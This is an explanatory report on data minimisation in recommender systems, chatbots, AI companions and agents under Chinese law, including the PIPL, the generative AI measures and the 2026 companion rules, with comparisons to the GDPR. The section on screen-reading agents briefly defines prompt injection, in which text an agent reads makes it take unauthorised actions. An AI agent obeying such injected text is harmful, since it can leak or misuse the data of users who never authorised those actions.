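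Biega and colleagues define two versions, both based on a permitted drop in quality rather than a share. The "global" version limits the average drop across all users, while the "per-user" version limits the drop for each person. Both keep the same number of records for everyone. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, let the number differ between people.

Suppose four customers of the restaurant app have each placed 40 orders, and the threshold is 95%. The table gives the quality of each customer's ranking as a share of what all 40 orders would achieve:

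| Customer | No orders | 3 orders | 10 orders | 20 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders noodles | 60% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Orders noodles or dumplings | 55% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Mostly orders Sichuan food | 50% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Rarely orders the same thing twice | 15% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| Average | 45% | 91% | 96% | 99% |

If only the average matters, 10 orders from each customer are enough, or 40 in total, but the fourth customer's ranking drops to 86%. If everyone has the same limit, protecting her ranking takes 20 orders each, or 80 in total. If the limit can vary, the app needs three orders from each of the first three customers and 20 from the fourth, or 29 in total. This protects everyone's ranking with the least data, but the fourth customer, who has the most unusual tastes, gives up the most privacy.

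### Film ratings with most of the data withheld

Biega and colleagues tested their definitions on about 2,500 users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They gave the system all the ratings from 70% of the users. For the other 30%, they set aside some ratings as a test and gave the system only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 of the rest.

They compared two common methods. The nearest-neighbour method predicts a rating from the 30 most similar users who have rated the film. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each film with 30 numbers and predicts a rating from how well they match, adjusting for how generous the user is and how popular the film is. The table shows the average prediction error on a scale from half a star to five stars when the researchers chose the ratings at random:

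| Ratings the system could see | Data withheld | Error, nearest neighbour | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

Withholding 90% of a user's ratings increased matrix factorisation's error by only 0.025 stars. The nearest-neighbour method's error rose by about four times as much.

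The researchers also tried six other ways of choosing ratings, such as the most recent, the user's favourites and the most widely rated films. Widely rated films worked best for the nearest-neighbour method, cutting its error with seven ratings from 1.013 to 0.966. For matrix factorisation, adding more favourites made predictions worse. The error rose from 0.886 with one favourite to 0.999 with fifteen, probably because favourites gave a lopsided picture of the user's taste.

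The losses were small partly because the test was easy. Three of the ten possible ratings made up 61% of the total, so a system could guess fairly well while knowing little about the user. It also had to rank only about 20 films per person, all of which that person had already rated. Matrix factorisation ordered them as well with one rating as with the full history, probably because the test hardly required personal data, not because one film reveals someone's taste. A second dataset, of places rated on Google, is closer to the restaurant app and showed similar trends.

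Some individuals also had substantial losses that the averages did not show. The researchers checked whether six characteristics, such as the number of ratings and the variety of genres, explained who lost most. For the nearest-neighbour method with three ratings, these characteristics explained at most 10% of the variation. An operator would therefore struggle to predict which customers a uniform limit would harm. Biega and colleagues think minority groups may need to supply more data for equally good service. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

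Trimming a history does not anonymise it either. When the researchers kept three random ratings per person, an average of about two was enough to single that person out in the dataset.

### The smallest history for each person

Leysen and colleagues used much larger datasets: MovieLens, Netflix ratings and the Million Song Dataset, which records what people listened to. They trained two recommendation models, ItemKNN and EASE, on some users' data and then trimmed the histories of other users. ItemKNN recommends items similar to those in a user's history. EASE, which is more accurate, learns how all the items relate to one another.

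Their own trimming method, greedy removal, works backwards from the full history:

1. Measure the quality of the recommendations with every item included.
2. Try leaving out each item in turn.
3. Remove the item that matters least, provided that quality stays above the threshold.
4. Repeat until no item can go without breaching the threshold.

They also tested methods that start with an empty history and add the most useful items. The table shows how much data remained under whichever of these methods removed the most:

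| Model and dataset | Data kept at 98% of full quality | Data kept at 100% of full quality |
|---|---|---|
| EASE, Netflix | 49.3% | 98.5% |
| EASE, MovieLens | 60.8% | 98.7% |
| EASE, Million Song | 67.3% | 97.8% |
| ItemKNN, Netflix | 27.0% | 92.5% |
| ItemKNN, MovieLens | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| ItemKNN, Million Song | 49.1% | 88.2% |

The researchers could discard between a third and 85% of the data if they accepted a 2% loss of quality. If they accepted no loss, they could discard almost nothing in most cases.

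The 100% column probably overstates how much data people need. Leysen and colleagues had no complete record of what each person would like, so they used the model's recommendations from the full history as the standard. Any change to those recommendations counts as a loss, even if the user would prefer the new list. When they tested trimmed Netflix histories against films they had held back, one trimming method gave ItemKNN recommendations about 1% better than those from the full histories.

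Users with longer histories needed a smaller share of their data. At a 99% target with EASE, Netflix users with fewer than 88 films kept 78% of their data on average, while those with 352 or more kept 46%. The choice of items also mattered. For users with 88 to 175 films, greedy removal kept 64% of the data, while adding films at random until quality was high enough kept 95%. An operator that deletes orders at random could therefore discard much less. The share needed also varied widely among people with equally long histories, which the researchers attribute to some having more complex tastes.

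Finding the smallest history takes a lot of computing. At the 98% target, greedy removal needed about 6,300 runs of EASE per Netflix user, so an app with a million similar users would need more than six billion. For the longest histories at the 99% target, greedy removal needed about 61,000 runs per user, and a more thorough search needed over 370,000. Simpler rules needed far fewer runs but kept more data.

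Leysen and colleagues conclude that large cuts in data are technically feasible but difficult in practice, and that a universal standard of necessity would be hard to implement. They also suggest that much of the data that services now hold may not be legally necessary for good recommendations. Their results support this suggestion for the data a system uses when it makes a recommendation, but they did not test how much data it needs for training. Both models had learned from the full histories of other users.

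### Language models

A language model can personalise an answer if the operator adds some of the user's past records to the prompt. Systems usually add a fixed number. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to add one record at a time and stop when another would not help enough to justify including it. The program can also add none. With one of the language models they used, it beat eight other selection methods on all six tasks, usually by one or two points.

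Liu and colleagues also trained the program to give more weight to records that are specific to the user. They replaced a user's record with a similar one from someone else and checked whether the answer got worse. If it didn't, the record was only serving as a general example. This would be a useful test of necessity for any service, because an operator doesn't need a customer's own order if a stranger's works equally well. But the method accounts for the length of the prompt rather than the loss of privacy, and the operator must still hold the user's whole history to select records from it.

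Users also put personal details into prompts. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the least revealing version of a prompt that still produced an equally useful answer. In open-ended conversations, they could remove 85.7% of the personal details for GPT-5 but only 19.3% for a very small model. When asked to predict which details were needed, models tended to keep too much, so an operator shouldn't rely on these predictions to decide what data a model requires.

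Some researchers want users to control which data is selected. *Structured Personalization* (2025) proposes choosing the smallest useful set of data for an AI agent within limits the user sets. By contrast, *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) argues that personalisation improves when an agent combines a user's data from several platforms. The two ideas are compatible if the user holds the combined data and each service receives only what it needs.

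### Alibaba without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a working Chinese service. Three of the five authors worked for Alibaba, which has an interest in the result, but the researchers assigned customers to groups at random, which makes the comparison more credible.

The experiment covered 555,800 customers on one ordinary day in the summer of 2019. One group saw a home page that recommended products based on their demographic details and past browsing, clicks and purchases. The other group's page used only information about products and merchants, so it mostly showed popular items. That page resembles what customers would see if they all switched off personalised recommendations. The search engine worked normally for both groups.

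A companion paper on the same experiment, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, gives results for both recommendations and search. The combined figures in the last row are the sums of the two rows above:

| Average per customer | With personal data | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended products viewed | 116.9 | 77.9 | −33% |
| Clicks on recommendations | 5.28 | 0.87 | −84% |
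| Sales from recommendations | 1.36 | 0.26 | −81% |
| Sales from search | 9.11 | 9.69 | +6% |
| Sales from both | 10.47 | 9.95 | −5% |

The 81% fall, which summaries of the experiment usually quote, covers only sales from the home page recommendations. Many customers who didn't see what they wanted there searched for it instead. Search made up for about half of the lost sales, so combined sales fell by only about 5%. The 5% figure is uncertain because the increase in search sales was only weakly significant. The combined number of orders fell by about 9%.

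Smaller sellers' sales from recommendations fell by 90%, compared with 79% for leading sellers, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun works. The number of different products on the home page dropped from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 took 90% of the recommendation slots. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer users and people from smaller cities and towns. A list of bestsellers suits people with common tastes, so removing personal data reduces fairness as well as sales.

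### Why trimming costs so much less than removal

The first few records about a person are usually more informative than later ones. In the example of the four customers, cutting the number of orders from 40 to 10 reduces average quality to 96%, but cutting it from 10 to none reduces quality to 45%. The Alibaba experiment compared only full data with none, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether using a month of purchases would have preserved most of the sales.

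The tasks also differed. Alibaba had to choose from about two billion listings, so knowing that someone wanted children's shoes ruled out nearly all of them. MovieLens users had already narrowed the choice to films they wanted to watch. The restaurant app falls between the two. It may have 300 places to rank, and distance and opening hours already rule out many poor suggestions without using a customer's history.

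The experiments also measured different outcomes. Trimming studies mostly measure whether a system predicts ratings or reproduces a list, while Alibaba measured what people clicked and bought. A small change in prediction error could noticeably affect sales, especially if it moves a product off the first screen, so a 2% loss in ranking quality may not mean a 2% loss in orders.

### Who sets the threshold?

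The PIPL doesn't set a quality threshold, so in practice the operator chooses one. This choice can affect the outcome of the test more than anything else, and an operator that wants to keep all its data can justify doing so by insisting on perfect quality. With EASE on Netflix, raising the quality target from 98% to 100% doubles the amount of data that counts as necessary.

A regulator applying Article 6 should therefore reject a 100% target unless the operator can show that small losses matter to users. The regulator could ask the operator to record its threshold in the impact assessment before running the test, to prevent the operator from choosing one that fits the result. The operator should also report how many people fall below the threshold, because some may have serious losses even when the average is acceptable.

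Comparing a system only with its own best performance can also let the operator of a better system keep more data to protect an advantage that users may not need. On Netflix data, EASE scored 0.375 for ranking quality with trimmed histories, while ItemKNN scored 0.324 with full ones. Yet at the 98% target, EASE kept 49% of the data and ItemKNN as little as 27%. A regulator could also ask whether the service would be good enough with less data, but would then have to decide what "good enough" means.

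### Does a drop in sales show that data is necessary?

Lost sales show that the data is valuable to the seller, but they are weaker evidence that the customer needs the seller to have it. Alibaba's customers could still search, and many found what they wanted that way. Taking an extra minute to find shoes is some loss of convenience, but a customer may lose nothing by not buying a lamp she had never thought about.

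Yuan and colleagues found signs that recommendations create demand as well as meet it. Without personal data, the home page showed customers more than four times as many grocery and furniture products, and customers then viewed 26% more of these products through search. Some of the sales that personalisation produces are therefore probably unplanned purchases. Customers may still be glad they made them, but sales figures alone can't show whether they are.

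The relevant measure depends on the stated purpose. If the restaurant app's purpose is to help customers find a meal they like, it should measure how quickly they choose, whether they order from the same place again and how they rate the food. Total spending would be a poor measure because the app could increase it by promoting expensive restaurants.

Sales still matter for policy. If small restaurants disappear from the list when the app stops using past orders, those restaurants and customers with unusual tastes lose out. That is a good reason to let people choose personalisation, but not a reason to require it or to keep every order they have placed.

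### Must an operator collect data to learn that it was not needed?

To find out how much data it needs about an individual customer, a service usually has to collect more than that first. Biega and colleagues point out that a service can't directly measure how much quality it would lose by leaving data out unless it has access to that data. Greedy removal has the same problem because it starts with the full history. If a restaurant app stores three years of a customer's orders to discover that three months would be enough, it has already collected the excess.

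The operator can avoid this for most customers by testing on a few:

1. It asks a sample of customers, perhaps 10,000 out of a million, for separate permission to use three years of their orders in a test.
2. It ranks restaurants for them using one month, three months, one year and three years of orders, and checks which rankings best predict what they order next.
3. It adopts the shortest period that meets the threshold it has already recorded.
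4. It applies that limit to everyone else and removes the test data once the test is over.

This produces one limit for everyone instead of the smallest history for each person, and volunteers may not be typical customers. It would still be a much better guide than the operator's intuition for choosing between three months and three years of history. A short period may be enough. Biega and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which matrix factorisation performed well with only the last one to seven days of a user's ratings, especially when few users limited their data. If everyone limited their data, the model would have less to learn from, so the operator should also test a model trained on short histories.

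Slokom and Larson (2021), in *Doing Data Right*, suggest studying minimisation with synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. Researchers could create users with short or long histories and test how much data a system needs without collecting more from anyone. This is a proposal for future research, and they report no results. Realistic synthetic users would also require someone to have first studied enough real users.

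A new service can take the simpler approach of starting with little data and collecting more only while the ranking keeps improving. The restaurant app could begin with a customer's last five orders and go further back if longer histories clearly help. An established operator that holds years of orders for refunds and disputes needs a separate legal ground to test the ranking on them, because testing is a new use of the data.

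## Chatbots, AI companions and agents

The operator of the restaurant app decides in advance what to record, such as orders and taps. A chatbot's operator has much less control because users can type whatever they like. Data minimisation therefore depends more on what the operator keeps and reuses than on what the chatbot collects. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, are even harder to limit because they look for information on their own.

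### What happens to a message

Suppose the restaurant app adds a chatbot. A customer asks it for a quiet place for two near her office on Friday. She explains that she can't eat gluten and that her guest, her mother, has just finished chemotherapy. A search form would have collected only the date, the area, the number of people and perhaps dietary needs. The chatbot has also received health information about the mother, who may never have used the app.

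The PIPL still applies to information that a customer volunteers. The 2020 version of GB/T 35273 counts it as collected, just like information that an app records automatically. The mother's illness may be useful, since the chatbot could avoid restaurants that serve mainly raw fish, but the operator would only need to keep "no raw fish" for that, not the reason.

The message can end up in several places, and deleting the chat has a different effect on each:

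| Where the message goes | Why | What deleting the chat does |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The app sends earlier messages to the model again with each new one, because the model doesn't otherwise remember them | The app stops sending them |
| Memory | A program picks out facts, such as "avoids gluten", and adds them to later conversations | The fact may remain unless the operator deletes it too |
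| Training data | The operator uses conversations to adjust the model | The operator can leave the message out of future training, but the current model has already learned from it |

A memory feature is in effect a profile written in sentences. A customer can check it more easily than a row of numbers, because she can read that the app has stored "avoids gluten" and delete it. But a sentence can disclose much more than a tag. If the app stores that she had chemotherapy, the chatbot might mention it months later while she is ordering lunch with colleagues.

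The operator can reduce this risk by storing preferences without the reasons behind them and by quickly deleting facts that concern only one dinner. It should also let people use the chatbot without its memory function, since under GB/T 41391 a function that only improves the user's experience is an extended function.

Training a model on the customer's message serves a different purpose from answering it. To find her a restaurant, the operator must process the message, but it doesn't have to use it to improve other people's answers. The operator therefore needs a legal ground for training. If it relied on consent and adds training later, it needs new consent. Training is also the hardest use to reverse, and language models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on.

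### The 2023 generative AI measures

China's first rules specifically for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other departments published them on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, according to Zhong Lun's comparison of the draft and final texts. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, according to an official question-and-answer document. The PIPL still applies to those companies.

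Article 11 bars providers from collecting personal information they don't need. They also may not unlawfully keep or share inputs and usage records that could identify a user. Users can ask to see, copy, correct or delete their personal information.

The ban on keeping identifying inputs covers only unlawful retention and sets no time limit. How long a provider may keep a chatbot conversation therefore depends on the PIPL's rule on the shortest necessary period. A provider can justify storing a history that users want to return to, but that doesn't entitle it to use the history for advertising.

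The April 2023 draft would also have barred providers from profiling users based on their inputs and usage. That rule would have made memory features difficult to offer, since they build a profile of the user from what she types. The final measures omit the rule. Zhong Lun finds their duties more restrained in general, and the measures more encouraging to the industry.

Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources. If the data includes personal information, the provider needs consent or another legal basis. *The "Hidden Reefs" of Data Compliance* (2026), a guide from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, advises providers to get users' authorisation before training on what they type. It adds that sensitive information needs separate consent.

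Common practice is looser, with nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China training on user data by default and letting people opt out, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. This practice is based on national standards for generative AI safety, such as TC260's 2024 security requirements, which suggest placing the opt-out no more than four taps from the main screen.

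A training setting that is on by default is hard to reconcile with the PIPL, which requires explicit and fully informed consent. A provider has only a weak argument that users consented to training on ordinary messages by accepting the privacy policy, and the argument fails for sensitive messages, which require separate consent.

### Rules for chatbots that keep people company

The CAC and four other departments issued measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, knowledge Q&A, work assistants, education and research among the services outside the measures, provided they don't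 involve such interaction.

It is less clear how the measures apply to a general chatbot that sometimes comforts people. While they were still a draft, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, a member of TC260, proposed a test that Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, describe. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met at least two of these conditions:

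- the system is actively recognising the user's emotions
- the result affects its answers
- it replies in a structured, empathetic style.

The restaurant app's chatbot would not meet all three conditions if it only found tables. It probably would if the operator turned it into a "dinner friend" that detected when a customer sounded lonely and warmly suggested comfort food. If it kept up that relationship for weeks, the measures would probably apply.

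Article 16 contains the main data rules. The table compares the final measures, using City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), with the draft of 27 December 2025, which the news site Huanqiu reproduces:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data, and for sensitive information | Separate consent only for interaction data that is sensitive information |
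| Giving chats to third parties | Clear consent, plus a guardian's separate consent for data collected in minor mode | Clear consent |
| Copying chats | Not mentioned | Users can copy them |
| Deleting chats | Users can delete them, and guardians can have a minor's chats deleted | Users can delete them |
| Recognising distress | Providers must assess users' emotions and dependence | Providers must identify safety risks, and act if they discover extreme emotions or dependence |
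| Contacts at registration | A guardian or emergency contact for minors and older people | Age, and a guardian or emergency contact, for users generally |

Both versions allow exceptions to the training and sharing rules where other legislation provides for them.

The final text no longer gives guardians a specific right to have a minor's chats deleted. Geopolitechs had objected that a parent who thought a 16-year-old was addicted could send one email and erase the whole history of a teenager who had confided in a virtual companion for years.

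### Why the training rule became narrower

Commentators had expected the CAC to soften the rule on training. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that almost all the companies affected train their models on user interactions, so having to ask users first would hurt them badly. They thought the CAC would hesitate to damage China's competitiveness in AI. Geopolitechs argued that good training data is already scarce and that requiring separate consent would make conversation data almost impossible to obtain. Analysts cited in CADE's *China moves to tighten rules on using chat logs* expected the draft to slow methods that rely on human feedback.

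All of them were writing about the draft, so these are plausible explanations for the change, not the CAC's own reasons. The argument about scarcity also raises doubts about current practice, because if hardly anyone would agree when asked clearly, most people who leave the default setting on have probably not made a real choice.

The final rule adds fairly little to the PIPL, which already requires separate consent for sensitive information. It mainly rules out the argument that training is part of the service contract and so needs no consent. Providers still need a legal ground to train on ordinary messages, but they can ask for consent together with other matters.

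Han Kun lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) interpret the measures more broadly in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. They describe separate consent as a requirement for training on data from human-like interaction in general, and expect that companies may have to change their opt-outs. The wording of Article 16 doesn't go that far. But asking for separate consent to all training may still be the safest approach, because conversations with a companion mix ordinary and sensitive information, as when a user mentions her antidepressants while complaining about work.

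A provider that wants to train only on ordinary messages must first find the sensitive ones. If 100,000 of a million messages are sensitive and a filter catches 95% of them, the other 5,000 would still enter the training data. The provider could reduce that number by discarding every conversation that contains a flagged message, but it would also lose many harmless messages.

Article 16 also refers only to users' own sensitive information. The customer who mentions her mother's chemotherapy could agree to training on her own gluten intolerance, but not on her mother's illness. The PIPL also protects the mother, and the operator has no practical way to ask for her consent. The operator should therefore remove such details even when the customer has agreed to training.

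Financial regulators' requirements for AI in banking and insurance include a ban on using personal information as training data, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Under the ban, firms don't have to sort sensitive messages from ordinary ones, but they also can't train on data that customers would willingly share.

### When a companion shuts down

IAPP reports that some major platforms suspended their human-like role-play features because of the new requirements. The companies behind ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that user-created agents would stop working on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. "Agent" here can mean a chatbot that a user has given a role or personality.

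Users could still view their chat histories during a transition period, and the platforms advised them to take screenshots or export the text. After 15 October, the platforms would handle the data under their privacy policies and users would be unable to recover it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026).

Users can lose access to their chats while the company still holds them. A privacy policy can't override the PIPL's general duty to delete personal information when a service ends. A platform that wanted to keep old chats to train its next model would need a separate legal ground, and separate consent for any sensitive personal information in them.

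### Does safety require more data?

The measures that restrict the use of chats also require providers to learn more about their users:

- Under Article 12, providers must ask users for necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact.
- Under Article 13, they must identify safety risks. If a user is clearly in danger of self-harm or faces a major financial loss, they must intervene and notify the guardian or emergency contact.
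- Under Article 14, they must identify minors and switch them to a minor mode. They need a parent or guardian's consent for users under 14, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18.
- Under Article 18, they must warn users who show signs of excessive dependence, and remind everyone about the time after each two hours of continuous use.

The two-hour reminder needs only a timer. Recognising dependence requires much more data, such as how often a user returns, whether she talks to the companion all night and what she tells it about her friends. Asking for an emergency contact also means collecting the name and number of another person, who may not know that a chatbot company has them.

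The case for these duties rests on serious harm. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) describe a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a character on Character.AI. They also cite Chinese media reports that an AI chat app induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist. A provider that knows nothing about its users' age or state of mind can do little to prevent such cases.

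Dong and Wang think the measures should go further, because classifying users mainly by age misses vulnerable adults. They propose using questionnaires and behavioural signals to assess users before they start high-risk features, and reassessing them if their behaviour changes. They accept that a person's mental state is usually sensitive information and that data minimisation applies to it. Their proposal would bar providers from using the results for commercial profiling or pricing.

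False alarms are one reason to be cautious. Suppose 1,000 of a companion app's million users are in serious danger in a given month. A detector that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. If the app notified a contact each time, it would tell thousands of families that a relative might be suicidal when she wasn't.

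Intervention can also do harm when the user really is at risk. The draft required a human operator to take over a conversation if a user clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. The final measures no longer mention a human takeover. Users may still hide their distress if they know the app could call their parents, and some may have nobody else to tell.

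Providers have a strong case for detecting when a user clearly says she is about to hurt herself, but a much weaker one for continuously scoring everyone's mood. Article 13 supports this distinction, because it requires providers to notify a contact only in clear and extreme situations and makes privacy protection a condition of identifying risks. A provider could check messages as they arrive and record a result only when it acts. It could also store an age band instead of a date of birth, and keep emergency contacts where its personalisation and advertising systems can't read them.

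The larger danger is that providers could reuse safety data for commercial purposes. A system that recognises loneliness in order to prevent harm could also identify when a user is most likely to pay for a virtual gift. Article 8 bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, but the measures don't expressly restrict safety data to safety uses. The PIPL's purpose limitation does so in general terms, and Dong and Wang's proposed ban on commercial use would make that restriction easier to enforce.

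Article 8 also bars these services from generating content that draws out private or personal information. This may be the most useful minimisation rule for companions, because it applies before the user has typed anything. But companions ask personal questions in ordinary conversation, so the rule will be hard to apply to anything subtler than asking for a password or an ID number.

### Agents that read the screen

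Unlike chatbots, agents can plan a task, use other programs and carry out the task with little human involvement. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) lists stolen login details, leaked company data and prompt injection among the risks that security researchers have found. In prompt injection, text that an agent reads contains instructions that cause it to take unauthorised actions. An agent with access to more data can do more damage if this happens.

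An agent can use the restaurant app in two ways. If the app offers an interface for other programs, the agent can send a request with the date, time and number of people, and receive a list of tables. Otherwise, it can operate the app much as a person would:

1. It captures an image of the screen.
2. A model identifies the text and buttons.
3. The agent simulates a tap or types some text.
4. It captures the screen again and repeats the process until it has made the booking.

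If the booking takes 20 steps, the agent may capture 20 images. Any of them could include the customer's past orders, her home address or a message from her doctor that appears at the top of the screen. Frost & Sullivan's *侵入式Agent产业治理白皮书* (2026) calls agents that work this way "invasive" and warns that they can read sensitive information without authorisation and carry out sensitive operations across apps.

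Under the PIPL's least-impact rule, an agent should use the interface if one is available. But app operators may refuse to offer one, partly because agents reduce their control over what users see. Reading the screen may then be the only way to complete the task, so what counts as necessary can depend on a commercial dispute that doesn't involve the user. Analysing the screen on the phone would help, because the images would not have to reach the agent company's servers. The CAC announced in July 2026 that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed their filings, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

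The texts that deal specifically with agents are recent, and the main ones so far are guidelines or voluntary commitments:

- On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued implementation guidelines. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes their aim as the orderly growth of agents.
- On 1 July the national standards committee issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents based on large models, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) records.
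- On 29 July TC260 opened a consultation, until 12 August, on a draft practice guide to the security of agents' interactions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026).

The Internet Society of China also released a self-regulatory pact in July on how agents collect and use personal information. The first signatories were Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other companies, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The pact can't reduce the signatories' duties under the PIPL, and breaching it isn't in itself unlawful. It could still be useful because companies such as Tencent and Alibaba develop agents and also run apps that people would want other companies' agents to use. These companies could agree on interfaces that make screen reading unnecessary.

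### The minimum for an open-ended task

Suppose the customer tells an agent on her phone to "book dinner with Lin on Friday". The purpose is clear, but it doesn't settle which information is necessary, because the agent works out the steps as it goes. Nearly everything on her phone could help a little:

| What the agent has to find out | Broad method | Narrower method |
|---|---|---|
| When she is free | Read her whole calendar | Check only whether Friday evening is free |
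| What Lin eats | Search a year of messages with Lin | Ask the customer |
| Where to look | Follow her position all day | Use the district she names, or one position |
| What she likes | Capture images of her past orders | Let the restaurant app rank places from its own records, if she has turned ranking on |
| How to book | Send the app a profile of both diners | Send the time, number of people and dietary needs |

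If "minimum scope" covered everything that might improve the dinner, it would exclude almost nothing, as with a ranking that aims to be as accurate as possible. A more workable approach is to apply the limit to each step. The agent should open the calendar only if it lacks a particular fact, such as whether she is free on Friday, and no less intrusive source can provide it. The CAC's draft app rules of January 2026 would similarly allow permissions only while someone is using the function that needs them.

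If an agent asked for permission at every step, the customer would tire of the requests and soon approve them all without reading. She could instead approve some access for the whole task, such as Friday's calendar and a single reading of her location. The agent would ask again before it read messages, used health information, paid for something or sent data to another company. Its access would end once it had booked the table.

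The broad methods may sometimes produce a better dinner, for example if Lin's messages show that he hates coriander and the customer has forgotten. But she can ask him, and searching a year of his messages would give the agent's operator a great deal of information about someone who never agreed to it. The PIPL's exemption for personal and family affairs covers the customer who keeps those messages, but not a company that processes them to provide a commercial service.

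The agent's operator and the restaurant app each have to justify what they keep. The restaurant needs the booking until the dinner is over, and perhaps a record of it afterwards in case of a dispute. The agent's operator may need to keep a record of the booking so that the customer can cancel, but it has no such reason to keep the 20 screen images. If it wants to use them to train the agent, it faces the same consent problem as a chatbot provider, with more people's data in each image.

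### AI training under EU law

The GDPR has no special rule on training with companion chats, so its general rules apply. Using special category data, such as health information, normally requires explicit consent. For ordinary messages, a company can also try to rely on its legitimate interests.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied the usual legitimate interests test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. Developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, but the processing isn't necessary if the company could develop the model with less personal data. Users' reasonable expectations also matter, so a provider that mentions training only deep in a long policy has a weaker case.

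Under the opinion, a trained model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain it, deliberately or not, through ordinary questions. Authorities must assess this case by case. If a company trained a model unlawfully but the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation merely because of that training. If the model contains personal data, the unlawful training may affect whether the company can lawfully use the model.

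The PIPL doesn't specify whether a model's parameters are personal information, so the board's test would be a useful guide for Chinese regulators too. The test also gives companies a reason to minimise data before training, because a model that wasn't trained on a user's medical history can't reproduce it.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for large-scale AI training, refusing to stop Meta from training on adult users' public posts. Users could opt out of the training. Training on private conversations with an AI companion would be harder to justify on this basis, because people have much less reason to expect it.

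European regulators also expect companion services to check ages. 段 and colleagues note that the Italian authority fined the companion app Replika €5 million, and Geopolitechs reports that the authority ordered it to correct its age checks. A provider in the EU therefore also has to collect some information to find out which users it must protect.

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its changes to the GDPR can take effect only after the European Parliament and the Council adopt them. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 interprets the existing regulation. The board has since added guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, which Merits & Tree lists among July 2026 developments.

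| Data used for training | China | GDPR without the Omnibus | Omnibus proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Usually consent | Consent or legitimate interests | Confirms that legitimate interests can apply, with an unconditional right to object |
| Sensitive data | Separate consent | Usually explicit consent | Adds an exception for data that remains despite efforts to avoid it |

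Under the proposed exception for sensitive data, a company would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal required disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to keep the data from appearing in the model's answers or reaching third parties. The exception makes most sense for text from the web, where a few medical details may be scattered among billions of pages. It would be a poor fit for companion chats, because a provider that invites people to discuss their feelings should expect to receive sensitive data.

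A company running an EU version of the restaurant chatbot could perhaps train on the request for a quiet table near the office without asking for consent, if it passed the balancing test and respected objections. It should first remove the sentence about chemotherapy, since only the mother could consent to its use.

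## Enforcement in campaigns, fines and courts

Most of the duties described so far leave a service's operator to judge how little data it needs. Chinese regulators check those judgements mainly through campaigns, in which they test thousands of apps for the same list of faults and order the operators to correct them. Users and prosecutors can also sue. These methods work well against faults that a tester can see on a phone, but they reveal much less about the data a service uses on its own servers to personalise.

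### Who enforces the law, and with what powers

The CAC shares enforcement for apps mainly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Luo notes that central and local branches of all three may hire outside institutions to test apps and may publish lists of those that fail. Several regulators can therefore examine the same app.

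Under Article 63 of the PIPL, regulators may question people, copy contracts and records, and inspect premises. They may also seize equipment if they have evidence that someone used it to break the law. Article 65 lets anyone report a violation and requires the regulator to tell that person the outcome.

Article 66 sets two levels of penalty:

| | Ordinary violation | Grave violation |
|---|---|---|
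| Who decides | Any responsible department | A provincial or national department |
| Orders to the company | Correct the fault, hand over unlawful income, suspend or close the app | Correct the fault, hand over unlawful income, suspend business; licences may also go |
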